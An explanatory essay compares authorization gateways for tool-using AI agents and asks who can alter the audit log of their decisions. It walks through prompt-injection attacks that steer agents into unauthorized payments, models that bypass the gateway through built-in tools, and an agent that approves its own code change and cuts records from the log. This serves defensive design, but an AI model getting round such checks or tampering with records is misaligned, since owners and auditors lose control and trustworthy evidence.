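# Trust in the Hosting Operator of AI Agent Authorization, and Accountability for Altered Records

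## Who runs an agent's permission system, and what does it mean to trust them?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. Some of the text the model produces takes the form of tool calls, which are structured requests to do things such as read a file, send an email, query a database or move money. In *aiAuthZ*, a design for checking these requests, Kodathala (2026) describes the tool call as "the point at which text becomes action". Kodathala uses "agent" for any model with tool access, including both a support chatbot that can issue refunds and a system that works alone for hours. Authorization is the decision whether a particular call may go ahead. An agent's permission system is the software that makes this decision, together with its rules and, usually, a log of its decisions.

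In principle the model could make the authorization decision itself, and many deployed systems simply instruct it to stay within policy. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios in which following the request meant doing something unauthorized. Among the models that completed every scenario, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half. Kodathala ran each scenario five times and counted a single dangerous call as a failure, which is a strict standard but a reasonable one when a single call can make an unauthorized payment. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and reached the usual conclusion that "the model proposes" and something outside the model has to decide on each call when it is made. A broad credential that the agent receives at the start and keeps does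 not provide that check.

So the decision moves out of the model and onto a server, and somebody runs that server.

### The parties

The *owner* is the person or organization the agent acts for. An agent has no legal personhood, and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes its identity as delegated by a person or organization. The answer to "who allowed this?" must therefore ultimately be a human being or a company. A *grant* is a recorded permission for the agent to take certain actions, such as paying invoices from known suppliers.

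The *harness* is the software that drives the model. As defined in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it "mediates between the model and its environment" and includes a permission model that sorts actions into automatic ones, ones that need approval and prohibited ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also makes the harness responsible for dispatching tool calls and instrumenting every step for logging. The software that carries out an agent's actions therefore usually also produces the log of them.

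An *authorization gateway* is a server that allows or refuses each tool call before it takes effect. Kodathala's gateway, in its default setting, only returns a verdict and leaves the execution to others; some gateways also forward the call. Behind the gateway sits a database that holds the grants. The *hosting operator*, or just operator, is the party that runs this server and this database, and with them the log. (Surapani and colleagues use "operator" for the organization that configures the agent and sets its policy. That can be somebody else: one company may write the rules and another may store them. Here the word always means the party in control of the machine.)

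A service such as a bank or a mail provider receives a request with a valid credential but may have very little information about where the request came from. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor that chose the action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that gets the request may be four separate entities.

An auditor, who may be an accountant, an insurer, a regulator or a court-appointed expert, was not present when the agent acted and must work from records. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked the public how to make agents log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie those actions to a human authorization (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

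### One company, several roles

One company can hold most of these roles. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documents a service that intercepts every request an agent sends through Amazon's gateway, checks it against rules in Amazon's policy engine and logs each decision through CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring product. Customers can write fine-grained rules, such as requiring approval before a transfer. AWS's security blog also lists a runtime for hosting agents as part of the same package. If a customer uses the whole package, Amazon hosts the agent, decides whether to allow its requests and keeps the record of those decisions.

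Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells something similar. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with a harness, a sandbox where the model's code runs, a vault for credentials and a "session", meaning an append-only log of everything that happened. The engineers separated these parts so that a crashed harness can resume from the log, and an attacker who tricks the model into reading its own environment finds no credentials there. This protects against crashes and a misled model, but does little to protect against Anthropic itself, because Anthropic runs the agent on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that customers define only the task, the tools and the guardrails. Anthropic also holds the session log, from which an auditor can reconstruct a whole run.

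Buying the pieces from one supplier is cheaper and less error-prone than connecting separate products, but the customer then relies on that supplier for a lot.

### What "trusted" means

In everyday speech, trusting someone means thinking well of them. Security engineers use the word differently, and most of the confusion in this area comes from mixing up the two senses. Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a widely used textbook, adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, in which a trusted component is "one whose failure can break the security policy", while a trustworthy one won't fail. Anderson gives the example of an NSA employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on his conduct, but he is not trustworthy.

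On this definition, whether a party is trusted depends on its position in the design, not its character. A party is trusted for a given guarantee if it could break that guarantee by misbehaving. For example, suppose the guarantee is "no money goes to a new account unless someone at the firm approved it". Anyone who can edit the permission database can break it by writing an approval or loosening the rule. Anyone who holds the bank credentials can break it by bypassing the gateway. An auditor who only reads last year's log can't break it, and so is not a trusted party for this purpose, however well respected.

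A party can also be trusted for one guarantee but not another. If a separate company keeps the log, the gateway's operator can still let a bad payment through, but it can no longer quietly remove the record of it.

### Five kinds of operator

An honest operator runs the software as agreed and does not alter the records. It is still a trusted party, because the guarantee holds only while the operator keeps doing both, and customers cannot directly check that it does.

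A careless operator can keep a bad record without meaning harm. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log four kinds of administrative action that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off the logging of its conversations and published the result without leaving an audit record. Microsoft had fixed all four gaps by early October. In November Datadog found that two of the gaps had returned, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers reported that they could not reproduce the problem. Pistachio's *Copilot broke your audit log* describes a related fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which sometimes read a file without the audit log showing it, and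 would do so on request. According to that account, Microsoft repaired the fault and chose not to notify customers.

In the next case, the operator is a victim. An intruder who controls the server has the operator's powers, including the power to edit the log. Agent infrastructure has already attracted such attacks. Kodathala's list of incidents includes backdoored builds of LiteLLM, a package that many developers use to route requests to language models. Users downloaded those builds about 47,000 times in the three hours before they disappeared. An honest operator who installed one could have been, in effect, a hostile party for that day.

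Another risk is a dishonest insider who acts against the company as well as its customers. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026) describes the case of the twins Sohaib and Muneeb Akhter, who worked for a contractor that hosted data for US government agencies. While still employed, Sohaib looked up the plaintext password of a person who had filed a discrimination complaint and gave it to his brother. The company fired both men in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. Over the next several hours, according to court records and trial evidence, they deleted about 96 government databases and destroyed evidence of their actions. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges. In an earlier release, the department reported an allegation that, about a minute after deleting a Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how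 to clear the system logs.

An operator that would benefit from altering a record is harder to deal with than one that is careless, has been hacked or has a rogue employee. Those companies would all prefer their records to be accurate, and will usually cooperate once someone finds a problem. Background checks, restricted access and a separate team for the logs all help against an insider, but they help much less when the instruction to alter a record comes from the management that all the teams report to.

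From the customer's side a missing row looks the same in every one of these cases.

### Fingerprints, shared keys and signatures

Three standard cryptographic tools recur in nearly every proposal for dealing with this.

A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. For a record *m*:

h = H(m)

With SHA-256, the function that Kodathala's gateway uses, the fingerprint *h* is always 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters. The same record always gives the same fingerprint. If one digit of an amount changes, the new fingerprint bears no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records that share one. This makes it easy to check whether two copies are identical. It says nothing about who wrote either of them, because anyone can compute a fingerprint of anything. (A hash chain, a log in which each record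 includes the fingerprint of the record before it, uses nothing more than this.)

A *message authentication code*, or MAC, adds a secret key *k* that both sides hold:

t = MAC(k, m)

The sender attaches the tag *t*, and the receiver recomputes it and compares the two. If they match, the receiver can conclude that the other party wrote the message, because only the two of them have the key and the receiver did not write it. An outsider can't draw that conclusion, because as far as the outsider can tell, either key holder could have produced the tag.

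A *digital signature* splits the key in two. The signer keeps a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*:

s = Sign(sk, m), and Verify(pk, m, s) answers yes or no

Anyone can check the signature *s*, but only someone with the private key can make one. This gives non-repudiation, which means that a third party who trusts neither side can verify who made a statement. A signature fails if the signed data changes at all. In Kodathala's tests, a signature over an image file verified on the untouched file and failed after every recompression, resizing, screenshot or crop. A signature also proves only that a certain key was used, so an operator that stores its customers' private keys can sign as any of them.

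The difference between a MAC and a signature matters when there is a dispute. Kodathala's gateway gives each user a secret key, and the user tags every message with an HMAC, which is a MAC built from a hash function. The gateway must hold the same keys to check the tags. It also issues receipts, which carry an HMAC too, to prove to people who were not present that a certain person authorized a certain action. The HMACs work well against outside forgers, and none of 25 attempts with a wrong key succeeded. They offer no protection against the gateway's operator, who has the right keys and could forge them, and Kodathala acknowledges that the design lacks the third-party non-repudiation of a signature.

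Common practice is weaker still. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys, which are secret strings that a program presents to gain access to a service. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) points out that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or program that has it can use it. The post also names financial transactions as an area that needs non-repudiation as a core feature.

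### An invoice-paying agent

The firm, the vendor and the figures in the following example are invented.

A firm, the owner, rents an agent from a vendor to pay its invoices. The vendor is the operator because it runs the harness and hosts the gateway, the permission database and the log. The firm's bank is the service that receives the calls. The grant lets the agent pay suppliers whom the firm has paid before. Any payment to a new account needs approval from the firm's finance manager, who clicks a button on the vendor's website. The only record of that click is a row in the vendor's database. Under the contract, the vendor must reimburse the firm for any payment that its system sends in violation of the grant.

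At the end of the month the log holds ten records. Nine are routine, but record 7 is a payment of 48,000 euros to a new account, and nobody at the firm approved it. A forged invoice may have led the model to make the payment, and a bug in the gateway may have let the call pass, but the cause hardly matters for the contract. As the log stands, the vendor owes the firm 48,000 euros and may lose other customers if the incident becomes public.

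The vendor could delete record 7. The firm's bank statement would still show the money leaving, but the vendor could claim that its agent never sent the payment and suggest that one of the firm's own staff did, since they can also log in to the bank.

It could change record 7 instead, for example by replacing "new account" with "known supplier". The grant allows payments to known suppliers without approval, so the agent would appear to have followed the firm's instructions, and the dispute would then be about who put that supplier on the list.

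The vendor could also add a false approval, dated a few minutes before the payment, in which the finance manager accepts the new account. This is probably the most useful of the three to the vendor, because it makes the vendor's failure look like the firm's own instruction. An auditor would find a payment with a matching approval, and the manager could only deny having given it. If approvals carried a MAC, the vendor could compute a valid tag for the false one, since it holds the key. If the manager signed approvals with a private key instead, the vendor could not forge the signature, provided that the key had never been on its servers.

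## What do current designs trust, and what do they defend against?

The vendor in the invoice example could rewrite record 7 because it runs the database. Most people who design authorization systems for agents worry instead about attackers like whoever wrote the forged invoice, whose hostile text reaches the model and steers it into a harmful tool call. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, shows how much such a design can do against that attacker and which parties it has to trust to do it.

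### How aiAuthZ checks a tool call

The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. That machine holds the rules, the users' keys and the log, so a model misled by a forged invoice can't rewrite its own permissions. Kodathala objects to permission prompts inside the agent's own software because an attacker who takes over the software also controls the prompts.

Each user shares a secret key with the gateway and has one of four roles: owner, member, guest or system. (A firm may own an agent and have many users, only some of whom have the owner role.) When a user writes to the agent, the user's software sends a tag along with the message:

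t = HMAC(k, [user, session, H(message), nonce, time])

The five fields are the user identifier, the session identifier, the SHA-256 fingerprint of the message, a *nonce* (a random value used only once) and the time. Both sides write the fields in the same fixed format, so they compute over identical bytes.

The gateway checks that the time is within a window, 300 seconds by default. It recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and compares the result with the tag it received. Then it checks that the nonce is new, and stores it. If someone intercepts a message and resends it, the message fails the nonce check within the window and the time check after that.

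The first valid message also ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. The most recent valid message stays active for a limited time, and every tool call must carry that message's identifier, so each call can be traced to a recent message from a known person. A document containing the text "the owner has approved this" doesn't change whom the gateway treats as the requester, because the document's writer doesn't have the owner's key.

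The gateway next applies its rules. It first looks up which roles may use the tool, and by default it refuses any tool the rules don't mention. It then checks the arguments of the call: file paths, web addresses, message recipients, and the size of what the agent wants to write. A guest may therefore be allowed to fetch web pages but not to send data to an unknown site. Finally, the gateway counts calls against a limit for each tool. Refused calls don't count, so an attacker can't use them to exhaust the quota. The gateway records its verdict and the reason in a hash-chained log before returning the verdict to the agent's software.

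If the finance manager asks the invoice-paying agent to pay the month's invoices and the forged one is among them, the identity check passes because the manager did send the message. Kodathala concedes that the binding to a person helps when the attacker is someone other than the active user, but does nothing about injected text that acts under the user's own authority. Only a rule about the arguments, such as a list of known payees, would have stopped the 48,000-euro payment.

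All of this also depends on the agent having no other way to act. Kodathala connected the gateway to two existing agent programs and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala offers a script that detects this configuration, a network setup that makes the gateway the only way out, and a broker that keeps passwords and API keys on the gateway and uses them only for allowed calls. With the broker, a tool that bypasses the gateway has no access to those secrets. Whoever deploys the system has to turn these measures on.

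### What the evaluation measured

The refusal rates of 38% to 100% given earlier are for the models without the gateway. They leave out a fifteenth model, Qwen3 Max, which refused one of the four scenarios it completed. It did not complete the other four because its provider limited the number of requests. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any of the 15 models.

That zero follows from the setup. Every scenario needed a tool that the policy reserves for the owner role, and Kodathala fixed the caller as a non-owner, so the gateway would have refused the call whichever model made it. Kodathala acknowledges this and makes the more modest claim that models differ widely in what they can be talked into, but that these differences don't affect whether the tool runs. The experiment supports that claim. The check also adds little delay, taking at most 0.03 milliseconds, while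 the model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

A second experiment shows more clearly which parts of the design block attacks. Kodathala took nine incidents from a red-teaming study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents, and ran them against three sets of rules. The full design blocked all nine. Rules that checked only arguments, and not who was asking, blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as the owner and asked for a tool that the owner legitimately uses, so a rule that ignores identity must either allow both requests or block both. Delegation tokens alone blocked none. Kodathala wrote the two weaker versions in the style of competing systems but did not run those systems, so the scores compare parts of the design and shouldn't be read as a ranking of products.

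The third test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Kodathala ran two models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 20 pairs of task and attack per condition. Neither model let an attack succeed even without a defense, so the gateway could not lower the attack success rate. It did block seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It blocked them using a list of known payees, and any system with the same list would have blocked the same calls.

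The list also reduced the share of attack-free tasks that the agents completed, from 100% to 80% for both models, because the gateway refused one legitimate payment to a new payee. Since one payment moved the figure by 20 points, the test can't have included many more than five such tasks, and the size of the drop is uncertain. But any firm that pays new suppliers will run into the same problem. The usual solution is to have a person approve first-time payments. The system then needs a record of that approval, which is the record the invoice vendor would most want to forge.

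### What aiAuthZ takes for granted

Kodathala's threat model treats the agent's process, the text it reads and every call it makes as hostile. The attacker can give the model any text, replay old messages, and try to take over another user's session or forge tags without the key.

Kodathala assumes that users' keys stay secret, that encryption protects network traffic, and that the gateway's machine and master encryption key are trustworthy. The master key protects the stored user keys, among other things. Kodathala writes that a "fully compromised gateway host defeats the design" and lists that case as out of scope, along with an owner who orders something destructive that the rules permit. The hosting operator is therefore a trusted party, in the previous section's sense, for every guarantee that aiAuthZ makes about what the agent may do.

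### Where other designs put their trust

The Open Agent Passport has a similar purpose to aiAuthZ. The framework that runs the agent pauses before each tool call and asks a policy engine for a decision. The engine compares the call with the agent's "passport", a signed list of what the agent may do, such as charge up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) considers attackers who inject text, take over a sub-agent, present valid credentials (stolen or not), or manipulate the details of a permitted call. The design assumes that the framework pauses and asks, that the engine evaluates the rules correctly, and that nobody has compromised the signing keys. Uchibeke says the guarantee that no call can bypass the check depends on the framework, because an adversary who controls the framework can skip the check.

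Uchibeke's company, APort, tested the system with a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Participants succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a strict one. The strict policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero dollars, so the result has the same explanation as Kodathala's zero. A follow-up, *APort Vault* (2026), extends the measurement to 14 models from eight labs and varies how the system enforces its rules, but the same party runs the system throughout.

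The Agent Identity Protocol relies less on any central server. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) describes a token that grows as agents delegate work. The person or system that starts a task signs the first block, which sets the permitted tools, a budget and an expiry time. Each agent that delegates part of the work adds a block with its own key, and can narrow the permissions but not widen them. The server that receives the tool call checks every block using only public keys, so a dishonest server could accept an unauthorized call but could not forge a grant. Prakash gives this as a reason to avoid tokens based on shared secrets, which let anyone who can check a grant also forge one.

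Prakash's threat model is unusual because its adversaries include a dishonest verifier, meaning a server that skips the checks. The protocol has no defense against this adversary, and Prakash assumes the verifier is honest. In the tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attacks, which fell into six categories such as expired tokens and widened permissions. None of the attacks involved a dishonest verifier. After finishing the work, the agent may add a final block reporting the result. By default, nobody else confirms this report.

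Some defenses, such as CaMeL and Progent, enforce their rules inside the agent's own process rather than on a separate machine. According to Kodathala, CaMeL turns the user's request into an explicit program before the model reads any untrusted data, so that the data can't change which steps the agent takes, and Progent checks each tool call against a list of minimal permissions. Kodathala regards enforcement inside the agent's process as a weakness but did not compare either system with aiAuthZ on a shared benchmark, and acknowledges that it remains to be shown whether moving the decision to another machine makes a measurable difference.

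Commey's design in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) trusts the agent least. It runs a coding agent in a sandbox whose only exit leads to a *broker*, a program that opens files, runs commands and makes network requests on the agent's behalf. Commey assumes that the attacker controls everything in the sandbox, including the model and the software around it. Two of 74 attacks succeeded and the broker held 14 for a person to review, whereas 56 succeeded against a list of allowed commands combined with an ordinary command sandbox. The design trusts the operating system's kernel, the broker and its configuration, the reviewer, and the "operator", which here means the person who writes the policy.

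The broker signs each log record and chains it to the previous one. When Commey ran the broker without the sandbox around the agent, the agent could edit the file of approvals to approve its own code change, and could cut records off the end of the log. The sandbox is meant to prevent such tampering. The broker, or anyone who controls it, can still write and sign any record.

*Matoi* (Wang, 2026) addresses the narrower question of when a system can reuse its earlier analysis of what an action will do. In Wang's example, a support agent refunds $73 and notifies an internal helpdesk. The analysis still applies if someone changes the dashboard's color theme, but not if someone redirects the notification to an outside address. The trusted parties in the original experiment include the issuer of the grants, the analysis software, the channel through which administrators change permissions, the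 system that carries out the refund, the database and the operating system's isolation. Wang adds that the tests do not show protection against somebody with access to the machine that holds the database or the signing key. They also do not prove that a customer intended the signed policy.

The last of these designs is the "Agent Identity Management System" (AIMS), proposed in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. AIMS is based largely on OAuth, the standard that lets an app use part of somebody's account without having the password. An *authorization server* evaluates the agent's request and issues an access token, which the agent presents to the service it wants to use. The language model must never have the credentials. Clicking "approve" in the agent's own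 interface doesn't count as authorization until the authorization server has turned that approval into a grant.

Kasselman and colleagues do not define their own adversary, and their security section refers readers to the standards they build on. They require "tamper-evident" audit records and list what each must contain, but let each deployment decide how to make the records tamper-evident and who keeps them. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's tracking page.

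The table compares these designs. Most of the threat models do not discuss a keeper who changes the log, so the last column is often based on who controls the key and the storage. The row on CaMeL and Progent relies on Kodathala's description.

| Design | Untrusted party | Trusted parties | Who holds the keys | Who can change the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | The agent, everything it reads and every call it makes | The gateway's host and master key; users, to keep their keys secret | The gateway and each user share a secret key | Whoever controls the gateway's database |
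| Open Agent Passport | Injected text, sub-agents, holders of valid credentials | The agent framework, the policy engine, the signing keys | The registry signs passports; the service signs its decisions | Whoever runs the log store and has the signing key, although the store is write-once |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Agents that receive delegated work | The server that checks the token | The initiating person or system and each agent have their own private keys | No central log; the agent that did the work writes the final report, or omits it |
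| CaMeL and Progent | Untrusted data and the model's calls | The agent's own process | No keys that identify the caller | Kodathala describes no log |
| Names Are Not Objects | Everything in the agent's sandbox | The kernel, the broker, the policy's author, the reviewer | The agent's sandbox has one key, the broker another | Whoever controls the broker; a kept receipt can expose a deletion |
| Matoi | Agents that alter, repeat or forge requests | Among others the grant issuer, the administrators' channel, the database and the operating system | The trusted side keeps the signing key | Anyone with access to the database's host |
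| AIMS | No stated adversary; the model may not see credentials | The authorization server | The authorization server signs tokens; each agent has its own credential | Left to the deployment |

### Why designers trust the operator

The choice looks less careless given what these designers were trying to prevent. In their survey, Surapani and colleagues list the positions an adversary may occupy: a careless or malicious user, someone who controls a web page or email that the agent reads, a compromised sub-agent, a dishonest tool provider, a network eavesdropper, and an insider who grants overly broad credentials. They treat the organization that runs the agent as a source of legitimate policy, one level below the human user. The insider is the only adversary they list on the operator's side.

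Evidence supports this focus. Kodathala classified seven of the 11 case studies in the red-teaming study as failures of identity or authorization, in which the agent acted on a message, document or other agent that it should not have believed. These cases show that deceived agents are a real problem, but they do not measure how often operators cheat, because people who spend two weeks attacking agents would not discover a hosting company that edits its logs.

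More generally, somebody has to control the policy. The agent must not be able to change the rules, but a person must be able to change them when a supplier moves to another bank or an employee leaves. Whoever has this power can also misuse it. A designer can choose which party gets it, and can make the trusted part small enough to inspect. Commey's trusted part is 3,164 lines of code, not counting libraries. Even so, Commey found eight flaws in it while building the attack suite and reviewing the code. Even with an honest operator, one of them would have let an agent get approval to read a harmless test certificate and then use that approval to read a file of passwords.

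A language model reads email from strangers and may do what they ask, while a gateway that compares a payee with a list doesn't read the email. The owner is therefore better off trusting the gateway with the decision than the model, even if the gateway's operator is only moderately reliable.

Speed is a weaker reason to choose shared keys over signatures than it seems. Kodathala chose shared keys partly for speed, and contrasts aiAuthZ's hundredths of a millisecond with the Open Agent Passport's 53 milliseconds. But Uchibeke attributes only about 10 of those 53 milliseconds to signing, and most of the rest to looking up the passport and evaluating the rules. Prakash measured 0.018 milliseconds to create a signed token and 0.049 to check it. These delays are negligible next to a model call that takes several seconds. The larger burden of signatures is that every user would need a private key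 and would have to avoid losing it, and many firms would gladly pay an operator to manage the keys for them.

The argument from policy explains why some party must be able to change the *current* rules, but not why the same party should be able to change the record of what the rules were in March or who approved a payment then. Most of these designs give one party both powers because one server is simpler to build and run than two.

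### When the owner is the operator

If the invoice firm runs aiAuthZ on its own machines, the operator and the owner are the same company, and falsifying the log for its own use would deceive only itself. This deployment suits Kodathala's threat model best. The threats are forged invoices and people who impersonate the finance manager, and the gateway handles both as long as the firm has written sensible rules and closed off the agent's other tools. Commey's broker also fits this case because it runs on the same machine as the agent.

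A firm that trusts itself, though, is trusting whoever administers the gateway. In aiAuthZ, a single admin role issues access tokens, sets the policy and exports the audit records. An administrator could add an accomplice to the list of payees, let a payment through, delete its audit entry and later give the auditor the altered file. The contractor's employees who deleted government databases had this kind of access. The firm can divide these jobs among different people, as it presumably already does with its bank accounts, and that is good enough for most internal purposes. Trusting the operator is reasonable here because the owner can inspect the machines, fire the administrator and restore the backups.

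### When a vendor hosts the system for the owner

In the original example, a vendor runs everything. Before a payment goes out, the vendor and the firm have largely the same interests, because the contract requires the vendor to reimburse unauthorized payments. The vendor therefore wants the gateway to catch forged invoices as much as the firm does, and trusting it to decide which payments to allow is fairly safe. After a bad payment, their interests diverge because the log determines who bears the loss.

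The designs protect the firm to different degrees, depending on who holds which key. In aiAuthZ, the vendor also holds the users' keys, so it could forge the manager's approval. In the Open Agent Passport, protection depends largely on who runs the registry. The specification lets any organization run one, so the firm could issue its own passports, but a firm that uses APort's hosted service relies on APort to issue them and to sign the decisions. By default, the system refuses calls when the authorization service is down, but the operator can make it allow them instead. The audit log, which the operator keeps, records this change.

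Under the Agent Identity Protocol, the firm could sign the first block of every grant on its own computer. The vendor's agents could then narrow the grant but not extend it to a new payee, provided that the bank, or another server outside the vendor's control, checked the token. Letting the vendor's website sign on the manager's behalf is more convenient but removes this protection. Under AIMS, a firm that runs its own authorization server similarly makes the grant itself, and the vendor's "approve" button only starts the process. If the firm uses the vendor's server instead, it still has to trust the vendor to make the grant.

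Current proposals for hosted agents place partial trust in the platform. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an Anthropic employee, adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform has a signing authority for each customer and uses it to vouch for that customer's agents. The authorization server that protects the customer's data or service accepts the platform's published keys once, and needs no separate step when the customer creates another agent, which is practical when hundreds of agents come and go. However, the platform could vouch for an agent that the customer never created, and the server would have no registration of its own to check against. The server still decides what each agent may do, so the platform can impersonate its customer's agents but cannot give them extra powers.

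For everyday work, a firm can trust the vendor much as it trusts its payroll provider. It knows who the vendor is, has a contract, and can compare the log with its bank statement each month. But the bank statement doesn't show who approved a payment inside the vendor's system.

### When the operator and an outside claimant are in dispute

Now the firm demands its money, and the vendor produces a log with the finance manager's approval in it. The log would count as valid under each of the designs above that keeps one, because the trusted party wrote it, but that party is now the defendant. The threat models exclude the event that the firm alleges, so the system's security test results, however good, do not answer the allegation.

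An owner that hosts its own gateway can become the operator that others distrust. Suppose the invoice firm runs aiAuthZ itself, and a supplier claims that the firm's agent accepted a price increase by email and that somebody at the firm had approved it. The firm's log contains no such approval. The firm can trust its own log, but the supplier has no reason to believe that the firm would preserve a record that costs it money.

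*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent's log has "no independent counterpart by default", because the agent writes it and nothing else records each action. If every relevant action must pass through a gateway, the gateway's log can serve as that counterpart, as long as the audited party doesn't write it. A firm that audits a rented agent with its own gateway meets that condition, but a vendor that defends itself with its own gateway's log does not.

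A claimant such as the supplier is also in a weaker position than a customer, because it never chose the operator, has no contract that lets it inspect the server, and may not learn that a log exists until a lawyer asks for it. By then the firm knows what the supplier will say.

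## What does accountability mean if the operator can alter the record?

Suppose the dispute over record 7 goes to an arbitrator who has no reason to trust either the firm or the vendor. The arbitrator has to decide whether the finance manager approved the 48,000-euro payment and, if not, who must answer for it. Accountability here means being able to show someone who trusts neither side what happened and who is answerable.

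Accountability has a broader meaning in law and politics. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By that definition the vendor is already accountable, because it must answer to the firm under the contract and then to the arbitrator. But the arbitrator's only written evidence about the approval is the vendor's own database.

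### Preventing, detecting, attributing and punishing

Calling someone to account for an altered record involves several jobs that are easy to run together.

Prevention would stop the vendor from changing record 7 at all. The firm can't do much about this while the vendor runs the database.

Detection means the firm finds out about the change. If it exported the log on the evening of the payment, it can compare its copy with the current log a month later and see that "new account" has become "known supplier".

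Attributing a change means showing to others who made it. Anyone with a text editor could have typed the rows in the exported file, so the vendor can reply that the firm altered its own copy, and the firm can't prove what it knows happened.

The last job is to impose a consequence, such as a refund, a lost contract or a prosecution. This is possible even when the other three jobs have failed, because a contract can make the vendor liable for any payment it cannot explain.

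Certificate Transparency, which helps browsers deal with false website certificates, provides only part of accountability. A certificate ties a web address to a cryptographic key, and the companies that issue certificates must enter them in public logs that anyone can search. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) explains that the system aims to expose false certificates and trace them to their issuers. It does not stop companies from issuing them, and it leaves punishment to others. This worked against Symantec, whose improper certificates turned up in the logs; browser makers later stopped accepting certificates from its old system. Treitz also checked the design with an automated proof tool and found that the basic version can assign blame correctly only if the log is honest. A log that colludes with an issuer can promise to list a certificate and then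 leave it out.

Attribution and punishment come after the event, which limits their value for payments that nobody can reverse. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) warn in *PeerReview* that accountability alone is not enough where a fault does serious and irreversible damage, and give the example of a cash machine that pays out money. An agent that pays invoices carries the same risk, so it needs a gateway that blocks bad payments in advance. An altered log is easier to remedy, because if somebody can later show what it used to contain, the arbitrator can still reach the right decision.

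### What security researchers require

In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) consider protocols that depend on parties such as notaries and voting authorities. They wanted these parties to be answerable for misbehavior, since this gives them a strong reason to follow the rules, but found that the field had no convincing general definition of accountability. As *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) describes their framework, the designer writes rules of the form "if this happens, these parties may be blamed". A *judge*, a procedure for examining evidence, then issues a verdict.

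In later work from the same line of research, Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write verdicts as logical formulas. The expression dis(A) means that the judge believes party A misbehaved. Verdicts can name one party or a group:

dis(vendor)

dis(vendor) ∨ dis(firm)

The lower formula means that at least one of the two misbehaved. A verdict is *fair* if it is true, so a fair judge never blames a party that followed the rules. The strongest level, *individual accountability*, requires the judge to name specific parties, all of whom misbehaved. At weaker levels, the judge only has to name a group that includes at least one culprit.

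Now put the arbitrator in the judge's place, with the vendor's log and the firm's bank statement as evidence. The log contains an approval and the manager denies having given it. Either the vendor wrote a false approval or the firm is denying a real one, so the best fair verdict is dis(vendor) ∨ dis(firm). Both sides knew that much before they hired the arbitrator. (An attacker may also have stolen the manager's password. Formal models commonly count anyone whose secrets an attacker holds as a misbehaving party, which simplifies the mathematics but is hard on the manager.)

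The manager knows whether the approval is real. Graf and colleagues call this *local accountability*, where a participant can use private information to catch misbehavior that outsiders can't see. Their example is a voter who notices that her ballot is missing from the public board. But the firm needs a verdict from an outside auditor, who has to work from whatever evidence the participants hand over.

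Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, require the verdict to name exactly those parties that caused the failure. Let φ be the goal, here that no money goes to a new account without the manager's approval, and let *t* be everything that really happened, including what no honest party saw. In simplified form, the correct verdict is

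V(t) = { S : misbehavior by the parties in S alone was enough to break φ, and no smaller group in S would have been enough }

A system provides accountability for φ if its judge always arrives at V(t), even though the judge sees only part of *t*. Since V(t) is empty exactly when φ held, such a judge can also tell whether anything went wrong, which is called *verifiability*. Kuesters and colleagues had likewise proved that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. The vendor's log doesn't provide even verifiability, because the arbitrator sees the same log whether the vendor forged the approval (φ failed) or the manager gave it (φ held).

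The condition about smaller groups matters when several parties contribute to a failure. Suppose record 7 survives intact and shows that a forged invoice misled the model while a bug let the call through. The invoice would have failed against a working gateway, and the bug alone would have sent no money, so on this test the forger and the vendor caused the loss together. Under the contract, the vendor pays regardless of the forger's part, which is sensible because the firm can find the vendor. Causing a loss therefore differs from being liable for it, and a record may be needed to establish either.

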